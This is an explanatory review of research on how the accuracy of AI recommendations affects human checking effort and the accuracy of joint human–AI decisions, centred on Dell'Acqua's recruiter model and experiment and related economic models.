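# Human effort and the accuracy of AI assistance: the experimental evidence

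## What it means for effort to fall as AI improves, and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a fact-checker sees a program's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, a recruiter sees which applicants an algorithm would interview, and a doctor entering a prescription sees a warning about one of the drugs. Before deciding, they can do some work of their own, such as reading the file or searching the web, or they can just accept the recommendation. Organisations keep people involved largely because AI makes mistakes and a person might catch some of them.

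The better the AI, the less often checking its recommendations reveals a mistake. A careful person who checks all morning will find many mistakes if one recommendation in four is wrong, but may find none if one in a hundred is. Effort crowd-out is the resulting fall in human effort, whether it comes from having AI advice at all or from advice that is better or more confident.

In the extreme case, called a reversal, people let so many mistakes through that their final decisions are less accurate with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one. This is a much stronger claim than that people check less, because people who check less can still decide better if the AI's improvement outweighs the mistakes they no longer catch. Even without a reversal, the final decisions may be no more accurate than the AI alone.

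### The arithmetic of a joint decision

AI-alone accuracy, written A, is the share of decisions that would be right if everyone always followed the AI. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's advice. A yes-or-no decision can come out right in two ways: the AI is right and the person goes along with it, or the AI is wrong and the person overrules it. Write o for the wrongful override rate, the share of the AI's right recommendations that the person overrules. Write k for the error-catching rate, the share of its wrong recommendations that the person overrules. Then:

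joint accuracy = A(1 − o) + (1 − A)k

(With more than two possible answers, k should count only the cases where the person overrules a wrong recommendation and lands on the right answer.)

Some invented numbers show how much turns on k.

| | A | o | k | Joint accuracy | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, vigilant person | 75% | 5% | 60% | 86.25% | +11.25 points |
| Weaker AI, less vigilant person | 75% | 5% | 40% | 81.25% | +6.25 points |
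| Better AI, inattentive person | 85% | 2% | 10% | 84.8% | −0.2 points |

If people are vigilant with the weaker AI and inattentive with the better one, the AI's accuracy rises by ten points but the accuracy of the final decisions falls by about one and a half, which is a reversal. If people catch only 40% of the weaker AI's mistakes, final decisions are comfortably more accurate with the better AI, even though people catch only 10% of its mistakes. With these numbers, the better AI leads to worse decisions only if people catch more than about 54% of the weaker AI's mistakes. A general argument that people make less effort when AI improves doesn't establish whether they are above or below that threshold.

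The last column is about what the person adds to the AI's accuracy. This gain is (1 − A)k − Ao, the mistakes caught minus the right answers spoiled. As A rises, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil, so the person has to be more discriminating to break even. To do so, k must be at least three times o when the AI is right 75% of the time, and at least nineteen times o when it is right 95% of the time.

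AI can greatly improve a person's accuracy even when the AI would be more accurate alone. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two AI models. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the researchers estimate that the stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would have done better without the human.

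k is an imperfect measure of effort. It can fall while people work as hard as ever, because a better AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. People can also do the work and then combine the evidence badly. Kong and colleagues' model includes no choice of effort, yet it still produces reversals. In the model, a person and an AI rely partly on the same evidence, and the person treats the AI's view as independent confirmation. She counts the shared evidence twice and gives too little relative weight to what only she knows. A more capable AI can give her more evidence to double-count. A reversal alone does not prove effort crowd-out, so a study needs a separate measure of effort to show it.

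### Relying too much and responding too little

The formula uses two separate rates because a single measure of reliance doesn't show whether people overrule the AI when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common single measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a scale. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and two people each follow it in 90% of cases. One overrules it exactly when it is wrong and is always right, while the other overrules it at random and is right 82% of the time.

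Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, as the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. Here it is more useful to define over-reliance more strictly, as following wrong AI advice when one's own judgment would have been right. Someone who could never have detected the AI's mistake is no worse off for accepting it.

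The two definitions can give very different rates of over-reliance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students simulated cases that each contained one prescribing error. With no alert system, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. With a system that failed to flag the error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed it in 77.8%. The usual definition treats the whole 77.8% as over-reliance, but under the strict one the rate is closer to the 29-point difference, since the same students missed about half of such errors without alerts.

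The opposite failing is under-response, which means giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 people saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, and copying the AI would have scored 73.3%. They beat the AI where its estimate was close to 50–50, but where its estimate was close to certain, they would have done better by copying it. They also spent less time on the near-certain statements, so the AI reduced their effort even though they trusted it too little. It is therefore a mistake to treat low effort as a sign of high trust.

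### What the measures of effort miss

Effort is the work a person puts into a case. Nobody observes it directly, so experiments use indirect measures. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, note that the burden of checking is often private to the person doing it and hard for an outside analyst to see.

Time per case is the most common proxy for effort and probably the easiest to misread. People speed up with practice, as participants in the fact-checking experiment did, with no sign of losing accuracy. Time spent working with an AI also includes writing prompts and reading replies. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did simple tasks either alone or with a chatbot. Completion times did not differ overall, but people who used the chatbot rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a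 seven-point scale from a standard workload questionnaire. Measuring time alone would have missed this difference. Across the experiment, time and felt effort correlated only weakly (r = 0.26). On one logic problem, chatbot users spent nearly two minutes longer reading replies than writing prompts.

Clicks are a more direct measure of checking, but they capture only what participants do inside the experimenter's software. Agarwal and colleagues supplied a link to a Google search with every statement and also asked participants whether they had used any outside source. Participants clicked the link in 36.0% of cases and reported using an outside source in 63.7%. In more than a quarter of cases, therefore, participants reported looking something up without a recorded click. Some may have opened their own browser tab, and others may have said they had checked when they hadn't, which is a common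 problem with self-reports.

Self-reports of time can also be inaccurate. Yu and colleagues asked a separate group of people to predict how long the tasks would take. Their predictions were about right for unaided work but almost a minute too low for work with AI.

Stand-ins for effort can even change in opposite directions. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, researchers told some participants beforehand that the system made errors. On one level of the interface, this group spent less time than the control group (an average of 121 seconds against 234) but clicked more (33 times against 28). The groups had only about 30 people each, and results varied widely within each, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of warnings. But a researcher who had recorded only time would have concluded that the warning made people careless, the opposite of what clicks alone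 would have suggested.

None of these measures captures thinking. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Judged by the sources they opened, those people would appear diligent. It therefore makes sense to collect several measures and put more weight on a result when they agree.

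### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a study finds that AI reduced effort. Compared with what?

One comparison is between having AI advice and having none, which Agarwal and colleagues made in the second stage of their experiment. Showing people the AI's estimate cut the time spent, the clicks and the reported use of sources by roughly a tenth each, and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Because only one AI was involved, a result like this can't show whether people would have made less accurate decisions with a better AI. Two AIs could both make people more accurate than they are unaided, with the weaker AI helping more.

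Another comparison is between confident and unsure advice from the same AI. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when it gave even odds. This large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment did not assign the AI's confidence at random. The statements that GPT-4o found easy were probably somewhat easier for people too, so part of the drop would have happened regardless of the AI's confidence. Confident estimates were also more accurate, which left people less to find out.

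A direct test for a reversal compares joint accuracy on the same task with a better AI and a worse one, as Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* does. An indirect test uses the fact that a better AI gives confident advice more often. If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, data from one AI can predict how they would do with another. Agarwal and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and find that it holds approximately, but varying the AI avoids the need for it.

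Comparing people who work with different AIs reliably shows the AI's effect only if chance decides who gets which one. Companies choose whether to adopt AI and how good a system to buy, and a hospital that buys the more accurate system may also have better doctors or sicker patients. A simple comparison with other hospitals would mix the effects of all these differences. If a coin toss decides who works with the better AI, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in their accuracy beyond what chance would produce comes from the AI. Random assignment doesn't show how the AI made the difference. If accuracy and effort both fall in the group with the better AI, the experiment establishes both effects, but showing that lower effort caused lower accuracy takes further argument.

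### When less effort does no harm

A fall in effort is often the right response to a better tool. Suppose that when a person checks an AI's answers, she corrects 60% of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers, and that when she doesn't check, she follows it. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking 100 cases produces about 11 more right decisions than following it. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking produces about 5 more. At 95%, it produces nearly 2 fewer, because she introduces more mistakes than she corrects. Dell'Acqua observes that with a perfect AI, people should hand over the whole task.

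Between those extremes, whether less checking is a problem depends on whose interests we count. Chen and colleagues separate the quality of the final decision from the person's net benefit, which is that quality minus the effort of gathering information. Someone who skips a tedious check that would have made her slightly more accurate may be acting sensibly for herself, while an employer or patient harmed by the mistake would have wanted the check done. Still, skipping checks needn't lower decision quality overall, because the advice itself carries information. For decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no fact, and under a standard model of the effort needed to gather information, Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average, however much checking it replaces. The guarantee fails when there are three or more possible states of the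 world, and it doesn't cover people who misjudge the evidence.

The loss from crowd-out also depends on whether the person could have caught the AI's mistakes. If she has the same information as the AI and would have made the same errors, accuracy doesn't fall when she stops making an effort. Human effort had more to add in the fact-checking experiment, because participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not. When the AI rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, participants were right 62% of the time. The medical students had a drug reference inside the prescribing software, and the researchers had told them to double-check alerts against it. When the alert system failed, the reference contained the information needed to spot the error, but in most cases the students still didn't catch it.

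## Economic models in which a better AI produces worse joint decisions

Economists have built several models in which a person sensibly checks an AI's work less when the AI is better, and the final decisions get worse. The model behind the recruiter experiment is simple enough to work through with a calculator.

### Dell'Acqua's model

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is good with prior probability p and bad otherwise. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, a(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

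The recruiter sees the score and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)(1−s)^(a−1)]

She can decide on that probability alone, or she can do some work, which costs her C and always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, so C is the cost of the work as a fraction of the value of being right. If she works, she gets 1 − C. If she doesn't, she picks the more likely answer, and her expected payoff is the probability that it is right. So she does better by working only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

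A more precise AI pushes that probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose half of all candidates are good, C is 0.1, and the AI gives a candidate a score of 0.8. If a = 2, the probability that he is good is 80%, so she checks. If a = 4, the same score makes the probability 98.5%, so she doesn't check.

Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that joint accuracy can fall as the AI becomes more precise. The proof starts from two extremes at which the recruiter is always right. She checks everyone if the AI is useless and nobody if it is perfect. With any AI in between, some scores are extreme enough for her to skip the check, and a few of those scores are misleading. As the AI improves, joint accuracy therefore falls from 100% and then climbs back to 100%, a pattern the paper calls U-shaped.

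The first extreme requires p to lie between C and 1 − C. If only one candidate in twenty were good and C were 0.1, a recruiter without an AI would reject every candidate without checking. An AI could then make her check more, because a high score would make a candidate worth checking. The theorem therefore fits decisions that start out fairly uncertain better than searches for rare faults.

### How deep is the dip?

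The proof doesn't settle how large the dip is or which AIs fall into it. To find out, take even prior odds and C = 0.1. (The numerical examples from here on are new calculations from the published formulas, not results that the papers report.)

With even odds, AI-alone accuracy is 1 − 2^(−a). The recruiter skips the check when the score is below t or above 1 − t, where t/(1 − t) = (1/9)^(1/(a−1)). She makes a mistake only if a good candidate scored below t or a bad one scored above 1 − t. A good candidate scores below t with probability t^a, and by symmetry a bad one scores above 1 − t with the same probability, so the joint error rate is t^a.

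| AI-alone accuracy | a | Cases she works on | Joint error | Share of AI mistakes she catches | Her payoff per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90.0 |
| 75% | 2 | 80% | 1.0% | 96% | 91.0 |
| 85% | 2.74 | 49% | 1.6% | 89% | 93.5 |
| 93.75% | 4 | 20% | 1.1% | 82% | 96.9 |
| 99% | 6.64 | 3% | 0.2% | 76% | 99.5 |

When the recruiter moves from the 75% AI to the 85% one, she skips 51% of cases rather than 20%, and her error rate on the cases she skips falls from 5% to about 3%. The advice she relies on is safer, but she relies on it so much more often that she makes more mistakes overall. Beyond about 85%, the advice improves faster than her reliance on it grows, and joint error falls again, so the 85% AI is almost exactly the worst one she could have. The two imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment also had accuracies of 75% and 85%.

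The reversal is small, at six extra mistakes per thousand candidates, and it occurs only when checking takes little effort. With C = 0.2, joint error is practically the same with the 75% AI (4.0%) and the 85% AI (4.1%). With C = 0.3, it is 9.0% and 7.1%, so a recruiter could behave exactly as the model describes and still make better decisions with the 85% AI. Joint accuracy still dips as the AI improves at these higher values of C, but the lowest point of the dip occurs with a weaker AI.

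The last column of the table is joint accuracy minus the recruiter's effort, and it increases with every row. When the 85% AI replaces the 75% one, joint accuracy falls by 0.6 points, but the recruiter does 31 fewer checks per hundred cases, and avoiding each check is worth a tenth of a right decision to her. She is better off overall, while the employer is worse off because it gains nothing from her saved effort.

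These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' proof that AI advice can't make a rational person's yes-or-no decisions worse on average, because the models treat effort differently. A person who can gather evidence bit by bit might stop once she is 90% sure. If an AI makes her 92% sure before she starts, she won't do any work, but she'll be no less sure than she would have been without it. Dell'Acqua's recruiter either does all the work and becomes certain or does none, so skipping it always leaves her less sure than doing it would. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the job. Looking up one decisive document is close to all or nothing, but someone reading a long file can stop partway through.

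### What if checking sometimes fails?

The recruiter in the example catches 96% of the weaker AI's mistakes and never overrules it when it is right. Real people seldom do nearly that well, and the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment did not.

The 85% AI produces worse joint decisions than the 75% AI only if the recruiter's own work is almost always right. Suppose she works on the same cases as before but gets the right answer only with probability h. Joint error is then t^a plus (1 − h) times the share of cases she works on, and the better AI leads to more errors only if h is above about 0.98. At h = 0.99, joint error is 1.8% with the weaker AI and 2.1% with the better one. At h = 0.95, it is 5.0% with the weaker AI and 4.0% with the better one, and at h = 0.90 it is 9.0% and 6.5%. The better AI does better at these lower values of h because the recruiter checks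 31 fewer cases per hundred with it, and so makes fewer mistakes of her own.

A recruiter who knew she was fallible would also check less, because checking would be worth less to her. Allowing for this leaves the threshold at about 0.98.

Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification, and writes that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped but the core tension would remain. At h = 0.95, with the recruiter adjusting what she checks, joint error is 5.0% with a useless AI, peaks at just under 6% with one that is right about 75% of the time, and is 4.7% at 85%. A dip in joint accuracy does remain, but it is over before the experiment's comparison. The model is therefore good evidence that a reversal is possible, but it gives little reason to expect one between two particular AIs.

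The paper's second theorem depends even more clearly on perfect checking. It shows that people with algorithm aversion, who think an AI is less accurate than it is, make better joint decisions. Someone who underrates the AI is less easily satisfied by its scores, so she checks more, and checking always finds the truth. If the recruiter has the 85% AI but believes it is the 75% one, she checks 75% of cases instead of 49%, and joint error falls from 1.6% to 0.2%. She is worse off, though, because the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the extra effort it takes.

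When checking is fallible, the same misjudgment helps only if h is above roughly 0.945. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the theorem leaves out cases in which the AI is more accurate than the person and her overconfidence makes the decision worse. Such cases do arise in practice, as when fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment doubted GPT-4o's near-certain estimates.

### Counting finished projects instead of accuracy

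Qi and Wang (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a better AI always helps if workers judge it correctly, and it can do harm only if they overrate it by enough.

Their worker has a fixed number of hours and an unlimited supply of projects. Each project takes a set-up time t₀. The AI then attempts it and fails with probability e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale (roughly the logarithm of its size or computing power) and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of task. The worker spends time t reviewing the output, and if it is wrong she fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−t). The project therefore succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs−t). She chooses t to maximise the number of successful projects, which is that probability times the number of projects she can fit in:

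successes = (1 − e^(−αs−t)) × hours / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Here is how she spends 100 units of time if set-up takes one unit and she judges the AI correctly.

| AI-alone success rate | Review time per project | Projects finished | Success rate per project | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 1.15 | 46.6 | 68.2% | 31.8 | 14.8 |
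| 30% | 0.60 | 62.6 | 61.5% | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |

The number of successes rises steadily, as Qi and Wang prove in general, but the success rate per project falls from 68% to 50% before it recovers. A formula in their proof implies this dip. As long as the worker does any reviewing, the success rate is (t + t₀)/(t + t₀ + 1), which shrinks as t does. Individual decisions show the same dip in Dell'Acqua's model. The two models' conclusions about whether a better AI helps differ because Qi and Wang also count the extra projects that the worker completes in the time she saves, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiter has a fixed pile of applications and her saved effort produces nothing.

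Which measure is right depends on the work. For a programmer with an endless list of small features to build, the number that end up working is a reasonable goal. A radiologist with forty scans to read can't make up for a missed tumour by reading another scan. The result also depends on the model's assumption that a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. Going from no AI to the 50% AI adds about 18 successes but about 35 failures. If each failure cost an employer more than roughly half of what a success brings in, and the worker ignored that cost, the employer would be better off without the AI.

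Qi and Wang also consider a worker who knows the AI's scale but misjudges α. If she overestimates it, she cuts her review time too fast. Suppose she thinks α is twice its true value. With an AI that succeeds 10% of the time, she believes the rate is 19%, and she still gains a little, achieving 33.2 successes against 31.8 without AI. With an AI that succeeds 29% of the time, she believes it succeeds half the time and stops reviewing altogether. She then completes 100 projects, but only 29.3 succeed, fewer than with the worse AI or with none. Had she judged this AI correctly, she would have achieved about 38 successes. This is the "scaling paradox" of the paper's title. It occurs only when she overestimates α by enough, and it ends once the AI is so good that nobody needs to review its work.

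Underrating the AI is safer than overrating it. The worker reviews too much and finishes too few projects, but a better AI still helps her, though less than it could. Her employer may even gain from her doubts, because in this part of the model the firm pays for every run of the AI and the worker ignores that expense. The firm would therefore like her to run the AI on fewer projects and take more care over each. In Qi and Wang's simulations, correcting a mild underestimate sometimes lowers the firm's profit, while correcting an overestimate always raises it. Doubt also helps in Dell'Acqua's second theorem, but there the reason is that checking never fails, not that running the AI costs money.

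Qi and Wang argue that such misjudgments will last because an AI's performance varies from task to task, new models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and someone who overrules the AI may never find out whether it was right. These reasons are plausible for people using general-purpose AI at work, but they apply less to an experiment like Dell'Acqua's, which tells participants how accurate their AI is. Telling people the AI's true accuracy should remove the scaling paradox, but it would not remove Dell'Acqua's reversal.

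### Reversals without any misjudgment

When the caseload is fixed, a reversal can occur even if the worker doesn't overrate the AI. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do the task herself, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She understands the AI perfectly and picks the option that is best for her. Having the AI never makes her worse off, since she can always ignore it, but it can harm her employer.

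A small improvement in the AI can cause a large drop in the success rate of the work. In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and succeeds 75% of the time on her own. Suppose that the effort of doing the task herself is equivalent to a loss of 2, and that she cannot spot the AI's mistakes. Doing the task herself is then worth 2.5 to her. Delegating to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time is worth 2.4, so she does the task herself. If the AI succeeds 61% of the time, delegating is worth 2.54, so she delegates, and the success rate of the work falls from 75% to 61%.

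This jump has a different cause from the dip in Dell'Acqua's model, where the person is better than the AI at everything but chooses how often to make the effort to look. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker may have no way to check the AI other than redoing the task, so her choice is close to all or nothing. The workers most at risk are good at the task but bad at spotting someone else's errors in it. Workers who are good at checking tend to become more valuable to the institution with AI. Adding a cost that rises steeply with the amount delegated turns the jump into a gradual slide, but some workers still delegate too much. If workers also overrate the AI, the losses spread to more of them.

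Huang and colleagues show how the model could be fitted to data using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patient cases. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses on 17 cases working alone and on 15 with AI advice, while the AI alone matched them on 14. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case with the AI. These results fit the theory, but the difference in the clinician's accuracy is only two cases, and they present the example as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of its causal claims.

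An earlier paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), models an employer who relies on a worker and an AI to search for a good project. The more often the AI succeeds, the less the worker's search matters, so she searches less. In a simple version where the worker and employer want the same project, the chance that the worker or the AI finds it falls from 100% with no AI to 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, then rises back to 100% as the AI becomes perfect. The employer may therefore choose an AI less reliable than the best available. When the worker has the final say, the employer may even prefer a biased AI whose choices the worker dislikes, because she will search harder to avoid them.

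Two models from 2025 reach similar conclusions, judging by Qi and Wang's brief descriptions. In Guan and colleagues' model of incentives, the machine that is most accurate on its own may not give the best overall results, because people respond to it strategically. In Lu and Tomlin's model of demand forecasting, giving managers a prediction machine may reduce the effort they put into their own forecasts.

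In most of these models, the loss arises because the person who checks the AI's work puts in the effort while someone else gets much of the benefit. An employer could try to correct this with pay, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

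## The recruiter experiment: design and results

Dell'Acqua tested the model's central prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters, giving most of them an AI and varying how accurate it was. Recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate made slightly more accurate decisions than those whose AI was about 85% accurate. They also spent much longer on each application, and the evidence for this is far stronger than the evidence that their decisions were more accurate.

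The study came out as a working paper in 2022. Dell'Acqua's Columbia University doctoral dissertation from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), has a chapter on how organisations can keep people engaged when they work with AI. The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. In June 2026, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on teamwork at Procter & Gamble, still cited the working paper, although its reference list gives a journal for another of Dell'Acqua's early experiments.

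### The task

The recruiters were freelancers on an online platform, and all had at least a year's experience in human resources. About three-quarters were women, and 89% worked from the United States. Dell'Acqua hired each of them for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25 and ranged from $5 to $100, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advertisement described a consultancy helping a large organisation to screen applicants. A real recruitment agency helped with the wording to make the job credible.

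Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering post, one at a time. The screen showed the applicant's name and buttons that each opened one part of the CV, such as education. For every applicant, the recruiter decided whether to offer an interview and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. They could choose to interview as many applicants as they liked. Their instructions were to judge only mathematical ability, because the client would deal with other requirements separately.

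This restriction allowed Dell'Acqua to score the recruiters' decisions. The applications used data from PIAAC, an OECD survey that tests the maths, reading and problem-solving of working-age adults in 24 countries. Recruiters were right to interview an applicant whose maths score was above a set threshold, and right to reject one whose score was below it. Ordinary hiring records can't be used to score every decision, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

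### The AIs and what recruiters knew about them

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to four groups, keeping the groups similar in gender, race, hourly rate, location and platform history. One group of 45 had no AI. As a benchmark, another 45 had a near-perfect AI, which was actually the correct answers from PIAAC.

The other two groups used real algorithms from an earlier experiment. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 programmers to write software that predicted people's maths scores from the biographical details in a job application. One group of 45 recruiters used the better AI, which was the most accurate of these algorithms and made the right recommendation for 85% of applicants. The other group, of 46, used the weaker AI, which combined two mid-ranked algorithms and was right for 75%. The weaker AI therefore made the kind of mistakes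 that real software makes on this task, rather than errors that an experimenter had planted.

Better tools don't always crowd out effort. Programmers who received better training data spent more hours on their algorithms, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort and to a stronger response to incentives. Better data made an hour of programming more productive, whereas a better recommendation leaves a recruiter with fewer mistakes to find.

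Recruiters read in their instructions that their AI's accuracy was "more than 99%", "about 85%" or "about 75%". The instructions also described the better AI as performing "very well", with "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the weaker one as performing "well", with "some mistakes" on close calls.

The work had three phases:

- In the first 4 applications, nobody had an AI. Recruiters learned after each decision whether it was right, and Dell'Acqua used these decisions to measure their initial accuracy.
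- In the next 8, recruiters in the three AI groups saw their AI's recommendations, and everyone still got feedback. These decisions didn't affect pay.
- In the last 32, the AI groups kept their AI but the feedback stopped. The main results come from this phase.

Over eight applications, the better AI would make about one mistake on average and the weaker AI about two. Recruiters therefore had little chance to learn how often the AI was wrong, and probably relied mostly on what the instructions had told them.

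Dell'Acqua left 19 recruiters out of the main analysis because they failed a simple attention check. They were spread evenly across the groups, and including them gives similar results. The remaining 162 recruiters made 5,184 decisions in the last phase. The 81 recruiters who used one of the two imperfect AIs made half of those decisions, and the comparison between the two AIs uses only that half.

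### Results for accuracy

Dell'Acqua preregistered two measures of accuracy: joint accuracy, and a score from 1 to 10 that also accounts for confidence. An extremely confident recruiter scored 10 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. A recruiter with no confidence scored 6 for a right decision and 5 for a wrong one.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
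| AI-alone accuracy | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| How often recruiters followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Joint accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua reports most of these results as differences from the group without AI, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics and the applications they saw. The table adds each difference to that group's average. Collins (2024) reads the accuracy figures the same way in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment.

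Recruiters with an AI did better on average than recruiters without one, but most of the improvement came from the near-perfect AI. Of the other two AIs, the weaker one raised joint accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, which is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the better one raised it by 2.1 points, which is not. If these two AIs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap of at least this one point about half the time (p = 0.52).

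The two groups differ more clearly on the confidence-weighted score. The weaker AI raised it by 0.29 points and the better AI by 0.08. The p-value for the difference is 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for the recruiters' experience and initial accuracy.

Confidence probably explains most of this 0.21-point difference between the two AIs. A recruiter who always chooses the second-highest rating, "very confident", scores 9 when right and 2 when wrong, so one more right decision in a hundred raises her average by 0.07. The group without AI scored almost exactly what it would have if everyone had always chosen this rating. By this rough calculation, the extra right decisions account for only a third of the gap. The rest arose because recruiters with the weaker AI were surer of their right decisions, less sure of their wrong ones, or both. This difference in confidence is useful to an employer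 who acts on the ratings, but any claim that recruiters made fewer right decisions with the stronger AI depends on the one-point gap in joint accuracy.

Recruiters also overruled accurate AIs too often. Those with the near-perfect AI rejected its advice 15% of the time, even though they had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases and had tried it out with feedback. All of those rejections were mistakes, so their joint accuracy was almost identical to the share of advice they followed. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its advice.

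As one would expect, recruiters followed more accurate AIs more often. However, the 53% figure for the weaker AI is oddly low. Two people who judged the applications independently and were each right 75% of the time would agree in more than 60% of cases, so "following" may not mean simple agreement here.

Dell'Acqua uses the same figures to estimate the effect of following advice. In the two groups with imperfect AIs, going from never to always following the AI is associated with a fall of 1.08 points in the confidence-weighted score, significant only at the 10% level, and a fall of 4 percentage points in joint accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are essentially the accuracy gap between the groups divided by the gap in how often they followed advice, so they add little to the comparison of the groups. They also assume that the AI's quality affected performance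 only through how often people followed it.

### Results for effort

Recruiters with the better AI did hardly any less work than recruiters with no AI. They spent 1.4 seconds less per application, a difference that could easily be chance, and even the near-perfect AI saved only 1.4 seconds. The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel", which Dell'Acqua took from drivers who stop paying attention when their car mostly drives itself, suggests a larger drop in effort.

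The weaker AI had a large effect in the other direction. Recruiters who used it spent 10.0 seconds more per application than those with no AI, a 50% increase. The increase is highly significant and remains 8.8 seconds after the further adjustments for experience and initial accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI therefore spent about 38% less time than those with the weaker AI, but nearly nine-tenths of this gap is due to the weaker AI slowing people down.

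Whether the experiment shows effort crowd-out depends on which groups are compared. Replacing the weaker AI with the better one would have reduced the time people spent, but giving the better AI to people who had been working alone would have changed it very little. In the worked example of Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, people do the most work when they have no AI, and even a 75%-accurate AI saves them some of it. The experiment may differ from the model because an unreliable recommendation gives a recruiter something extra to think about, particularly when it contradicts her first impression.

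The number of clicks did not differ reliably between the groups. Recruiters with the weaker AI clicked 8.7 times per application, and those with the better AI clicked 8.2 times (p = 0.29). Adjusting for experience and initial accuracy shrinks the gap. Recruiters with the weaker AI therefore spent much longer on roughly the same amount of information. They may have read it more carefully or compared their own view with the AI's, or they may just have hesitated.

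Recruiters with the weaker AI took 12.5 seconds longer than those without AI in the first 16 scored applications, but only 7.8 seconds longer in the last 16. The whole scored phase lasted only about 16 minutes, at 30 seconds per application, so someone who screens applications every day might well stop taking the extra time.

Recruiters' accuracy didn't fall as they spent less time. Those with the weaker AI improved by about 3 percentage points between the two halves of the scored phase, but recruiters with no AI also improved, and those with the better AI improved by slightly more. Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved, but practice at the task itself would explain their improvement.

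### Experienced and inexperienced recruiters

After the task, recruiters answered questions about their background. Dell'Acqua classed the 72% who agreed that they had considerable recruiting experience as highly experienced, and similarly separated the 30% who had experience of AI advice in recruiting from the rest. Joint accuracy in each subgroup was as follows.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
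|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruiting experience | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More recruiting experience | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
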